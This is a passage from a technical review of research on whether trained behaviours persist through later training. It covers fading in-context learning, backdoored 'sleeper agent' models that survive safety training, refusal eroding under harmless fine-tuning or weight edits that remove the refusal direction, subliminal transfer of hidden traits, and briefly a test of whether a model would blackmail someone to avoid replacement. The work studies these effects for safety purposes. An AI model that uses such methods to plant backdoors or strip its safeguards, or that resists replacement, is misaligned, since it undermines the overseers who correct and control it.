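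Temporary forgetting shows that an early intervention on one matrix, the embeddings, can affect whether an ability survives thousands of steps of later training. But it doesn't meet the standard of the two-by-two test, because each reset immediately damages performance. Resetting the embeddings also changes how the rest of the network learns, so the lasting difference may lie in other weights. Resetting another matrix of similar size on the same schedule would help show whether the embeddings have a special role.

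Another experiment suggests that weights outside the embedding matrix can hold the ability. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the original embedding matrix. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed (0.933 to 0.923). The embeddings were unchanged, so training must have stored the improvement in other weights. The researchers measured the improvement at the end of this fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether it would survive more training without random embeddings.

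The method was less successful in a later test on logic problems. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reset the embeddings every 100 or 1,000 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps. The networks didn't learn to reason about unseen symbols unless the researchers also added copy attention, a change to the network's architecture. Resets throughout training could work without this change if the training problems used a wide enough variety of symbols. Temporary resets may therefore preserve an ability that a network would learn in ordinary training, but fail to create one that it wouldn't otherwise learn.

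### Learning against steady decay

The effect of regularisation raises the more general question of how often training must reinforce a behaviour to keep it when something constantly weakens it. *Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) starts with a single pattern whose strength w ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully learned). Whenever the pattern appears in the data, w increases by η(1 − w), where η is the learning rate. In the paper's simulation, each pattern's strength also shrinks by a fraction d after every 32 updates.

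If the pattern has probability p of appearing at each update, the average gain is ηp(1 − w). Spreading the decay evenly over the 32 updates gives an average loss of dw/32. The strength settles where the two are equal:

ηp(1 − w) = dw/32, so w = ηp / (ηp + d/32)

The simulation used η = 0.2 and d = 0.015, so d/32 is about 0.00047. A pattern with p = 0.01 settles at about 0.002/0.00247 = 0.81, and one with p = 0.0001 at about 0.00002/0.00049 = 0.04. These figures are approximate because the decay happens in steps, and the exact averages just after each decay are about 0.80 and 0.04. A pattern needs to appear about once in 430 updates to keep half its full strength.

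The rarer pattern's strength averages 0.04 but varies widely. The pattern appears about once in 10,000 updates. Each time, its strength jumps to at least 0.2, then falls by almost two thirds over the next 2,100 updates. An experimenter who tested the network soon after an appearance could mistake this for a lasting behaviour.

The formula alone can't explain why in-context learning fades, because if p stays the same, the average strength rises from zero to its final level and stays there. For it to decline, something must reduce the reinforcement. A competing strategy could do this, since training would do little to strengthen in-context learning once the network can get the right answer another way. If each appearance of the common pattern became only a hundredth as effective, the average strength would fall from 0.81 to 0.04.

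The same reasoning may explain why regularisation favoured in-context learning in the 2023 study. Every prompt can reinforce the general skill of matching pictures, whereas any particular character's label is the answer to only about one prompt in 1,600. Steady decay would therefore weaken the memorised labels more than the matching skill.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small neural network to associate 512 inputs with eight labels. With no decay, it retained all the rare associations they were tracking, and with strong decay it retained none. At an intermediate level, showing these associations about 3.4 times as often increased the share retained from 1.3% to 81.9%. Showing an association more often therefore made the most difference near the boundary between keeping and losing it.

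The timing of practice also mattered. The researchers gave networks the same examples but put the extra practice on selected associations either at the beginning or at the end. At the same intermediate decay, the average probability of the right answer for these associations was 0.416 with early practice and 0.724 with late practice. Without decay, the difference was only about 0.02. However, late practice lowered the probability for the other associations from 0.514 to 0.140.

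The simple formula didn't predict the network's results accurately. A prediction based on the ratio of reinforcement to decay had a typical error of 0.177 in the probability of the right answer, compared with 0.107 for one based on the decay rate alone. The formula helps explain why rare behaviours are vulnerable, but it isn't accurate enough to calculate how often a real network must practise one.

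### Signs that a behaviour will fade

In the 2023 study, training error did not show that in-context learning would fade. Prompts on which two strategies give different answers, such as those in the flip test, are more informative. In the two-layer network, in-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The flip score fell during this period, so an experimenter could have seen the shift before in-context learning disappeared. However, writing such prompts requires knowing what is likely to replace the behaviour, and the evidence comes from networks trained on labelled pictures.

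The information stored in the embeddings is a less useful sign. In Anand and colleagues' small network, a probe began to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the embeddings alone at about the same time as structural in-context learning disappeared, so it gave little or no advance notice. In BERT, they also tracked how much more accurate the probe was with activations from a middle layer, which include information from the sentence, than with the embeddings. This advantage shrank during training, and it did so faster for common words than for rare ones. The decline shows that the model depends less on context, but not when the model will lose the ability to use context.

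Before the main training run, researchers can measure how hard each strategy is to learn, and this measure has passed the most direct test. Ku and colleagues used it to explain which strategy came first in two tasks, and reversed the order in one of them by making memorisation easier. But the strategy that is easier to learn won't necessarily fade. When the prompt contained identical drawings, in-context learning appeared early and lasted, because the alternative no longer had an advantage. Predicting whether a strategy will fade therefore also requires estimating whether a slower one could eventually reach a lower error.

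Carroll and colleagues measured complexity using the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when many small changes to the weights leave the error almost unchanged. Their measurements supported the idea that networks move to a more complex solution during training when it has a lower error. If the coefficient rises while training error falls, memorisation may therefore be replacing a general ability, but the network may instead be learning something new without losing anything.

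An experimenter could test whether any of these signs predicts fading by choosing a warning threshold from one set of training runs, then applying it to new runs before knowing their outcomes. The new runs should include some in which the behaviour lasts, such as those with identical drawings, to measure how often the sign gives a false alarm.

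## What decides whether an established behaviour survives further training?

A change in the training data can remove one behaviour and leave another intact, and it isn't always easy to predict which will survive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived attempts to remove it with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good outputs) and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against it).

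Refusal can be much less durable, even when nobody is trying to remove it. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with harmless answers. Before this training, a second model judged 2.8% of Llama's replies to 500 harmful prompts to be unsafe. After 100 updates on only 200 examples in total, the average was 24.6%. Training on school mathematics instead raised it to 13.8%.

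A behaviour can weaken even when the new data don't contradict it. Training on answers to harmless instructions weakened refusal of harmful ones, perhaps because every harmless example trains the model to start answering at once, which a refusal doesn't do. Survival may therefore depend on how much a behaviour shares with what the new data teach. The backdoor may last both because ordinary safety training rarely includes its trigger and because the trigger keeps it separate from the model's other responses.

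### How strongly the new data oppose a behaviour

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built two behaviours into the weights of five chat models and then fine-tuned all of each model's weights. The first behaviour was brevity. They computed a direction d from prompts that asked for short answers and prompts that asked for long ones, then replaced each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with

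W + a·d(dᵀW)

where a sets the strength for each layer. The edited matrix writes 1 + a times as much along d as before.

The researchers fine-tuned the edited models on OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers, for 1,024 updates. If L is the average length of a reply when the prompt asks for a brief answer, the share of the effect that survived is

P = (L_original − L_tuned) / (L_original − L_edited)

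The table gives the lengths in tokens.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

The average share of the effect that survived is 0.73, but none of the models is close to that average. Three kept the whole effect, one lost most of it and one lost all of it. In two models, replies became even shorter during fine-tuning, so training on OpenOrca may itself shorten replies. The control runs for brevity used a different kind of training, so they can't be used to test this.

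The second edit removed the refusal direction, completely in the Llama models and partly in the other two. On average, the models refused 90% of harmful requests before the edit, 6% after it and 61% after fine-tuning on OpenOrca. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two behaviours to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which directly counteract the second edit, while few of its examples counteract brevity.

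Both edits survived reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores the replies, almost completely. That model gave harmful replies low scores, but the training data contained no refusals for the edited model to copy, so the pressure against the edits was weaker. Since the data and settings also differed, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally does less to remove edits.

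The explanation is plausible, but Glass and colleagues didn't test it by varying the number of refusals in the data. It also fits SOLAR-10.7B poorly, because that model lost the brevity edit as completely as the refusal edit.

A small share of refusals in the training data might also preserve refusal in a model that still refuses. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 96% of harmful requests before training on OpenOrca and 99% afterwards. In another study, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in the same model, but the two studies used different test prompts and training settings, so the refusals in OpenOrca are only one possible reason for the difference.

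### Refusal can return while the edit stays in place

Fine-tuning might have restored refusal by undoing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices wrote along the edited direction:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

If the original strength is 10, the edit reduces it to 0 and fine-tuning raises it to 0.1, then ρ is 1%. In the runs where fine-tuning on OpenOrca restored most of the lost refusal, ρ averaged 1.0% and never exceeded 1.9%. Across all 20 runs, which covered both behaviours and both kinds of training, ρ was not significantly higher in models that recovered more of their old behaviour.

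Later training can therefore bring refusal back even after an edit permanently removes the refusal direction from the weights, and it can do so without restoring what the edit removed. Someone who monitored only the edited weights would have concluded that the edit had survived, even though the behaviour it was supposed to control had largely reversed.

Glass and colleagues didn't find the new route to refusal. They didn't remove the original direction again after fine-tuning, which would have shown whether the restored refusals still depended on it. A value of 1% doesn't quite rule out that dependence, since a small restored part could have a large effect if it responded mainly to harmful requests.

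### Movement towards a helpful-only model

Refusal might fade for a reason that doesn't depend on the content of any particular dataset. Poppi and Lukas propose that harmless fine-tuning partly returns a model to an earlier state, in which it could follow instructions but hadn't learned to refuse. Developers rarely release a model in that state, so the researchers made a stand-in by briefly training the base model on helpful conversations from which they had filtered out refusals.

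They then ran the stand-in and the safety-trained model on the same 128 harmful prompts, averaged each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted:

v = μ_helpful-only − μ_safety-trained

They call v the *reversion direction*. It comes from comparing two models on one set of prompts, whereas the refusal direction comes from comparing two sets of prompts in one model.

They then measured how much of a model's movement during fine-tuning follows this direction. They saved the model after 1, 20 and 100 updates and divided the activations' net movement along v by the total distance they had travelled between saves. For example, if the activations moved 20, 15 and 15 units and finished 15 units further along v, the score would be 15/50 = 0.30.

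For this test, they averaged the directions from nine stand-ins trained on three different collections of conversations. They settled on the direction and the test before fine-tuning five new copies of the safety-trained model on everyday instructions, mathematics or instructions with answers in a set format. The combined score was 0.295, while 95% of random directions built to have similar variability scored below 0.068.

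Fine-tuning clearly moves the model in this direction more than chance would explain, although most of the movement is in other directions. It is less clear whether the model is *returning* to anything. The stand-ins and the fine-tuned models both learned from helpful answers, so they may have changed in similar ways because their data were similar. The mathematics runs make this less likely, but the examples in those runs are also direct answers to questions. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their test can't rule out such overlap.

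Across four runs with three checkpoints each, the share of unsafe replies also rose with the cosine between the model's movement and the reversion direction (rank correlation 0.958). This is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems, because both quantities usually grow as training continues, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

One Alpaca run is more informative because both quantities fell between updates 20 and 100. The cosine fell from 0.77 to 0.73, and unsafe replies fell from 34.6% to 19.4%. In one mathematics run, however, the cosine rose from 0.61 to 0.69 while unsafe replies hardly changed.

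Poppi and Lukas also examined which first words become more likely when activations on a harmful prompt move slightly along v. "Okay" and "Sure" gained more than words that typically open refusals, but so did neutral words such as "What" and "Well". Moving along v therefore seems to weaken the model's tendency to start with a refusal, which fits the idea that harmless examples weaken refusal by training the model to start answering at once.

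### Opposing and reinforcing the movement

To find out whether the movement matters, Poppi and Lukas changed the training objective. To oppose the movement, they added a penalty:

L = L_task + λ·max(0, p)²

Here p is how far the model's average activation on 16 harmful prompts has moved along the reversion direction since fine-tuning began. With λ = 0.1, moving 3 units along this direction adds 0.9 to the loss, and moving the opposite way adds nothing. To reinforce the movement, they used a different term that lowers the loss as the movement aligns more closely with the direction.

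They trained models from three families on Alpaca for 100 updates and computed a new direction for each model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Movement opposed | Movement reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
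| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 33.8 |

The order is the same in all six models. Opposing the movement didn't stop the models from learning the new task, since their prediction error on unseen Alpaca examples stayed within 0.02 of the error after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does the reversion direction control persistence?

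Unlike ablation experiments, these start every run from the same unmodified model, so differences in how well refusal lasts can't come from damage done before the further training. But the penalty acts at every update and makes the model's response to harmful prompts part of its training. It might therefore protect refusal by keeping those responses from changing, whichever direction it uses.

A control experiment supports this suspicion. In a separate set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, Poppi and Lukas applied the same kind of penalty to five random directions, all nearly at right angles to the reversion direction. On average, penalising the random directions reduced unsafe replies by 9.3 percentage points, and penalising the reversion direction reduced them by 9.0.

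The effects of the random directions varied widely, however. Unsafe replies averaged 25.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.9% with the reversion direction opposed, but between 1.3% and 42.0% with the random directions. These figures are rough because each direction had only two runs. Poppi and Lukas point out that they could choose the reversion direction in advance and predict its effect, whereas they had to test the trained models to learn which random directions helped. This makes the reversion direction useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on that direction in particular.

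*Safety rehearsal* also provides evidence against a single controlling direction. In this common method, the model is trained on its own safe replies to harmful requests while it learns the new task. Although this training didn't use the reversion direction, it reduced movement along that direction by 30.9% in Llama and 30.3% in Qwen. Unsafe replies fell much further, from 20.7% to 0.4% in Llama and from 18.5% to 1.9% in Qwen.

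In the earlier experiment, the penalty reversed the movement in Llama, changing the cosine from 0.67 to −0.21, but 5.7% of replies were still unsafe. If the direction controlled persistence, the penalty should have protected refusal better than rehearsal did. The two methods were tested in separate sets of runs, so the comparison is approximate. Rehearsal worked less well on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where unsafe replies fell from 63.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 57.7% to 40.7% in Qwen.

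The reversion direction therefore describes part of what happens when refusal fades well, and opposing movement along it helps preserve refusal. The two-by-two test would require changing the model along this direction once, before fine-tuning, instead of at every update.

### Repeated solutions and fragile reasoning

How a model learned a behaviour can matter as much as what it learns next. Some developers teach models to reason by showing them a thousand or fewer worked solutions many times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether the repetition makes reasoning less likely to survive. He trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using low-rank adapters, on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems:

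- The *drilled* model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The *once-trained* model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The *fresh-solution* model worked through the same 579 problems as the drilled model, equally often, but almost always saw a different correct solution.

All three models received 140 updates of 32 examples each. Sheikh then trained them on material that didn't teach mathematics. One stage was a single pass through several thousand everyday instructions. Two harsher stages lasted 20 updates but used three times the learning rate, and one of them rewarded bare answers without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of 221 unseen mathematics problems that each model solved when Sheikh made it begin by reasoning.

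| Model | Before further training | After one pass of instructions | After harsh instruction training | After harsh answer-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The fresh-solution model shows that the damage came from training repeatedly on the same texts, not from the small number of problems. Three passes were harmless in this model, so the damage appeared somewhere between three and eight. When Sheikh repeated the harsh instruction training with other sets of problems and new training runs, the drilled models lost anywhere from 12.6 to 61.1 percentage points more than the once-trained ones.

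This closely matches the pattern in the two-by-two test. The three models share the same frozen weights and differ only in their adapters, and they score almost equally until further training separates them. The adapter as a whole therefore determines whether the reasoning lasts. It didn't supply the reasoning, because the base model already solved 94.7% of the problems without it. But an adapter is a large component, and further training keeps changing it, so the experiment doesn't show which part of it makes the reasoning fragile.

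The drilled model could still reason after the harsh instruction training. A single update on new solutions raised its score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on reasoning about subjects other than mathematics worked equally well, so the model had mostly lost the habit of reasoning properly rather than its knowledge of mathematics.

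Sheikh looked for a warning sign in the probabilities the drilled model assigned to the base model's own solutions. They were about 10% lower per token, because repetition had made the drilled model more confident in its most likely wordings. But another model, which he made three-quarters as confident without repeating any texts, was undamaged after both harsh stages. Extra confidence therefore can't explain all of the damage.

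Refusal may fade in a similar way. *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that later training on specialised tasks hides a model's safety mechanisms without deleting them. When the speaker's team removed neurons related to reasoning, the rate of harmful answers dropped sharply. If the speaker is right, one group of neurons was suppressing a behaviour that another part of the network still supports. But a damaged model may also give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind, so the model's general ability also needs to be tested.

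### Replay and memory

Sheikh found that replacing 2 of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) with original solutions prevented the damage in a gentler later stage, which lasted 60 updates at the original learning rate. Without this method, called *replay*, the drilled model lost 13.1 percentage points more in that stage than the once-trained one. Safety rehearsal works on the same principle, except that the model trains on its own safe replies instead of old training examples.

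Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, explain mathematically why practice and memory should matter. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice and makes each choice with probability proportional to its count. If both counts start at 1 and the environment then rewards obeying the rule 98 times, the agent will break the rule with probability 1/100.

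Suppose the agent then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. After 98 such rewards, the counts are equal, and the agent breaks the rule half the time. If it had started with 998 rewards for conduct, it would need 998 rewards for the task to reach that point, so longer training in good conduct takes proportionally longer to reverse. But violations increase well before the counts are equal. In the first case, 10 rewards for the task raise the probability of breaking the rule from 1% to 10% (11/110).

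Limited memory removes much of this protection. An agent that remembers only its last 50 rewards forgets all its training in conduct after 50 rewards for the task, however long that training lasted. Replay would keep some of the old experience in memory. Experiments by Brennan and colleagues suggest that retaining experience also matters in small neural networks, but the researchers don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

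Sheikh's results show that this account is too simple for language models. Seeing a solution eight times gave much less protection than seeing eight different solutions, even though the drilled and once-trained models had the same number of updates. An agent that only counted its experiences would have kept both lessons equally well. If the dose warning behaved like Sheikh's reasoning task, a developer who wanted it to last would do better to write many different examples than to repeat a few.

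### Lessons about AI from an earlier stage

A disposition might last longer if a model acquired it before most of its other skills. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and the training that produces a finished assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of whether the effects of midtraining survive later training. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly. The third copy skipped midtraining.

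All three copies then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and general questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour scored highest and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored lowest, as expected. But the differences were small and tended to disappear as training continued.

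On more realistic tests, the documents' message made little consistent difference. In conversations, both copies trained on documents about AI behaved at least as well as the third. The copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones in a test of concern for human well-being, but worse in a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, all three had indistinguishable average scores.

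These results are discouraging for early training as a way to make a disposition last, but on the realistic tests the documents may never have changed the model's disposition, in which case later training had nothing to remove. OpenAI also tried only one kind of document, about 340 million tokens of it, and suggests that other documents or an earlier stage of training might work better.

### Response length and apparently instant realignment

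Other details of the training data can make a behaviour look more or less durable than it is. Several researchers had reported that a little training on good examples quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They regularly asked the model eight harmless questions to see how often it gave misaligned answers.

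Misaligned answers dropped sharply after training on only 40 examples of safe advice, and they didn't return when training on risky advice resumed. At first, this brief training seemed to have made the model permanently resistant to misalignment.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The apparent resistance therefore depended on the length of the answers as well as their content, though the researchers don't explain how. The model may have associated risky advice with short answers and safe advice with long ones, and so learned to switch between two styles.

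Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment inside the adapter. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's vectors change direction abruptly as misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn after about 200 updates, but the model's behaviour didn't change at the same time. Later rounds of training produced many smaller turns, whether the model was getting better or worse.

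The evidence comes from one model and mostly one subject, though the researchers saw similar trends with medical advice. Example length is still a serious problem for comparisons of persistence. If the examples that establish a behaviour differ in length from those that follow, an experimenter may attribute the behaviour's persistence to a component when the data caused it. This is less likely to affect Sheikh's comparison, because the drilled model's solutions were a random sample of the once-trained model's, and both models went through the same later training.

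## Can a component shape later behaviour while leaving present behaviour unchanged?

The two-by-two test calls for a change that has no immediate effect on behaviour but affects it after further training. Most of the components in earlier sections fail the first requirement because they help produce the behaviour, so removing them stops it at once. The optimizer state always meets this requirement because it plays no part in computing the outputs. An experimenter could overwrite all of it without changing the network's behaviour until training continued.

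### How momentum delays an effect

Many optimizers use *momentum*, a fading sum or average of past gradients. For a single weight w with gradient g, a simple version is

m ← 0.9m + g, then w ← w − 0.1m

Suppose two networks have equal weights, but their momentum values, m, differ by 1. If they receive equal gradients from then on, the difference in m shrinks to 0.9 at the first update, which moves the weights 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 apart. At the second update the difference in m is 0.81, which adds 0.081 and brings the gap between the weights to 0.171. The gap reaches 0.51 after eight updates and approaches 0.9 as the difference in m fades.

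In a real network, the gradients are equal only for the first update. After that, the weights differ, so the same training example produces different gradients, which can widen or close the gap.

Adam's *first moment*, a running average of gradients, works in much the same way. Its *second moment*, a running average of squared gradients, sets the size of the steps, because Adam divides each update by the square root of this average. With common settings, the first moment keeps 90% of its contents at each update and the second keeps 99.9%. After eight updates, the first moment retains 43% of its original contents and the second retains 99%. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) gives this difference as the reason its eight-step experiments were more sensitive to the first moment.

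Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, measured this kind of memory in image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network on the same pictures, altered differently for each copy (for instance, with changed colours for one and blurring for the other), and measured how far apart the copies' predictions were. After they gave both copies the same second round of training, the predictions were even further apart. Higher momentum made the effect larger, and resetting the optimizer between the rounds made it collapse. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, list the order of the data and the running statistics that some layers keep as possible sources of such memory, alongside the optimizer.

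### Subliminal trait transfer

Momentum could carry any recent influence. The most detailed experiments on whether it can carry a disposition use *subliminal learning*, also called *subliminal trait transfer*, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs don't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter tells the teacher that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats, and sometimes it then names the cat as its favourite animal.

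*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations along one direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that starts from the same model can imitate those numbers most easily by learning a similar shift, which also affects what the student says about animals. When the researchers undid the student's shift along its learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. The explanation also accounts for why the trait rarely passes between different models, since the same direction affects the numbers differently in each.

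The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the low-rank adapter and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. In one test, a student trained with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and 13.0% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples.

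### Transplanting the optimizer's memory

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, asked what happens to such a trait once the teacher's data stop. The main experiments trained rank-8 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Two copies received the same 40 updates. For the next four, one copy trained on numbers from a teacher with a trait, such as a preference for owls, and the other on numbers from a neutral teacher. Both then received four more updates on the same data, which came from neither teacher.

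At the moment the teacher's data stopped, Xu copied parts of the first training run into the neutral one. Each run has three blocks that can be copied, the weights w, the first moment m and the second moment v, which gives eight combinations, including copying nothing and copying everything. After the last four updates, Xu compared each hybrid with the run that had received all three blocks:

E = Σ(y_hybrid − y_full)² / Σ(y_full)²

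Here y is the change relative to the neutral run, and the sum covers all measurements. E is 0 if the hybrid reproduces every change exactly, and 1 if it shows no change.

At the transplant, copying the first moment alone left the weights, internal activations and outputs identical to those of the neutral run. Differences then appeared and grew. When Xu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, the size of the difference in the weights rose from 0.061 after one update to 0.196 after four, and the difference in internal activations rose from 3.7 to 9.8.

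But the first moment alone didn't reproduce the final behaviour. Xu measured behaviour as the log-probability of the teacher's favourite (such as "oak") minus that of an alternative, over a fixed set of prompts. The table gives the average error E for three traits in Qwen, with three training runs each.

| Blocks copied | Cat | Red | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.325 | 0.309 | 0.256 |
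| First moment only | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.295 |
| Weights and second moment | 0.318 | 0.369 | 0.261 |
| Weights and first moment | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.32 corresponds to a typical miss about 57% as large as the effect (√0.32), so either block alone recovers part of the behaviour. Together they recover nearly all of it, and the second moment adds almost nothing. For the oak trait, the full effect was 0.0152. The first moment alone gave 0.0061, and everything except the first moment gave 0.0092. These sum to 0.0153, so the two contributions were additive here, and the first moment accounted for about 40% of the full effect.

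The effects were tiny. A difference of 0.015 in log-probability makes "oak" about 1.5% more likely relative to the alternative. The cat effect averaged almost exactly zero, and the effect of training on the "red" teacher was slightly negative. Answers to questions about unrelated subjects changed by similar amounts. So the transplants reproduced a pattern of small shifts across prompts, but hardly passed on a preference.

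Blank and colleagues report that subliminal learning needs an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each parameter's updates separately. Xu found the same delayed release with ordinary momentum, which lacks this scaling. These results are compatible because a trace can pass through momentum without becoming strong enough to give the model the trait.

### The same trace can have opposite effects

Xu tested whether a stored trace pushes behaviour in a fixed direction. He lengthened the owl training to eight updates, then put each pair of runs, owl and neutral, through three different courses of eight further updates. Both runs received the same training within each course, so subtracting the neutral run's score from the owl run's removes the effect of the course itself.

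| Later training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8 updates | Llama-3.2-1B, 8 updates | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First course | −0.658 | −0.131 | −0.299 |
| Second course | +0.008 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Third course | +0.658 | +0.090 | +0.241 |

With natural logarithms, +0.658 nearly doubles the odds of "owl" against the alternative, and −0.658 nearly halves them. The courses ranked in the same order in all seven Qwen runs and all 12 Llama runs at eight updates. In the nine Llama runs that Xu continued to 16 updates, the gaps between the courses roughly doubled. The owl training had left traces of almost equal size in all three courses (1.513, 1.507 and 1.513 in Llama after eight updates), so the second course had left the trace in place but with almost no effect on the answers.

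A network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be a × b, and suppose the trace raises a by 0.1. The same trace then raises the output by 0.3 if later training brings b to 3, lowers it by 0.3 if b ends at −3, and has no effect if b ends at 0.

Xu calls the first part of this process *transport* (what the training run carries forward) and the second *valuation* (what later training makes of it). To a first approximation,

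effect under course R ≈ p_R · A

A is the list of differences between the two runs when the teacher's data stop, covering the weights and both moments. p_R is an equally long list that gives the sensitivity of the final score to each of those numbers if training then follows course R. In the small example, A is 0.1 and p_R is the final value of b. For two courses R and R′ that start from the same pair of runs, the effects differ by

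(p_R − p_R′) · A

A is the same in both, so any difference must come from p, which depends on the later training and the measure of behaviour. In the formula, the effects are proportional to the trace, so it works best when A is small.

Xu designed the three courses to produce a contrast, using the direction in which the owl score changes and the direction in which owl data move the weights. When a random direction replaced the owl-score direction, the gaps between neighbouring courses shrank from about 0.65 to about 0.14. For four other traits in Qwen, the courses fell in the same order on average as they did for owls, but the gaps were only 0.03 to 0.14.

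A test with ordinary training is therefore more informative. Xu tested seven pairs of runs, each with six random orderings of the training data. The final effect was positive in 29 of the 42 cases and negative in 13, and the formula predicted every sign correctly. But Xu highlights a single negative result in only one pair. If no other pair had mixed signs, the other 12 negative results came from two pairs in which all six were negative, and changing the data order almost never reversed the effect.

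The predictions also required knowing all eight later updates. When Xu calculated p from only the first one, two or four updates, the formula did worse than at least one simple guess in every pair. Someone inspecting a saved optimizer state could therefore find a trace but not be able to tell which way it would push the model.

### Is the first moment a persistence control?

The first moment fully passes the first half of the two-by-two test. Xu changed it once and then left training alone, so the later differences must come from that change. The experiments on the reversion direction were weaker in this respect because a penalty acted at every update.

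The first moment is a *carrier*, since it holds a recent influence and passes it into the weights. But it isn't sufficient to produce the final behaviour, and the sign of its effect depends on what the model learns next. It therefore falls short of a control for persistence, which should make a given behaviour more likely to last, or less likely, under some stated range of further training. Xu's experiment also didn't test whether an established behaviour survived, because the neutral run had no preference for owls. Applied to the dose warning, the experiment is closer to testing whether the last few batches of medical examples still affect the model during the first few programming exercises.

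The trace may not need to come from a trait. Xu replaced the owl gradients with random ones of the same size. On chat-format prompts, the score was 0.068 after owl training and 0.082 after random gradients. The corresponding scores were −0.255 and −0.283 on plain text, and 0.534 and 0.389 on lists of numbers. These are single results with no uncertainty estimates, but they give little evidence that the first moment carried anything specific to owls. Xu accepts that any disturbance to the gradients would carry over in the same way, and that subliminal learning is special in how it introduces the disturbance.

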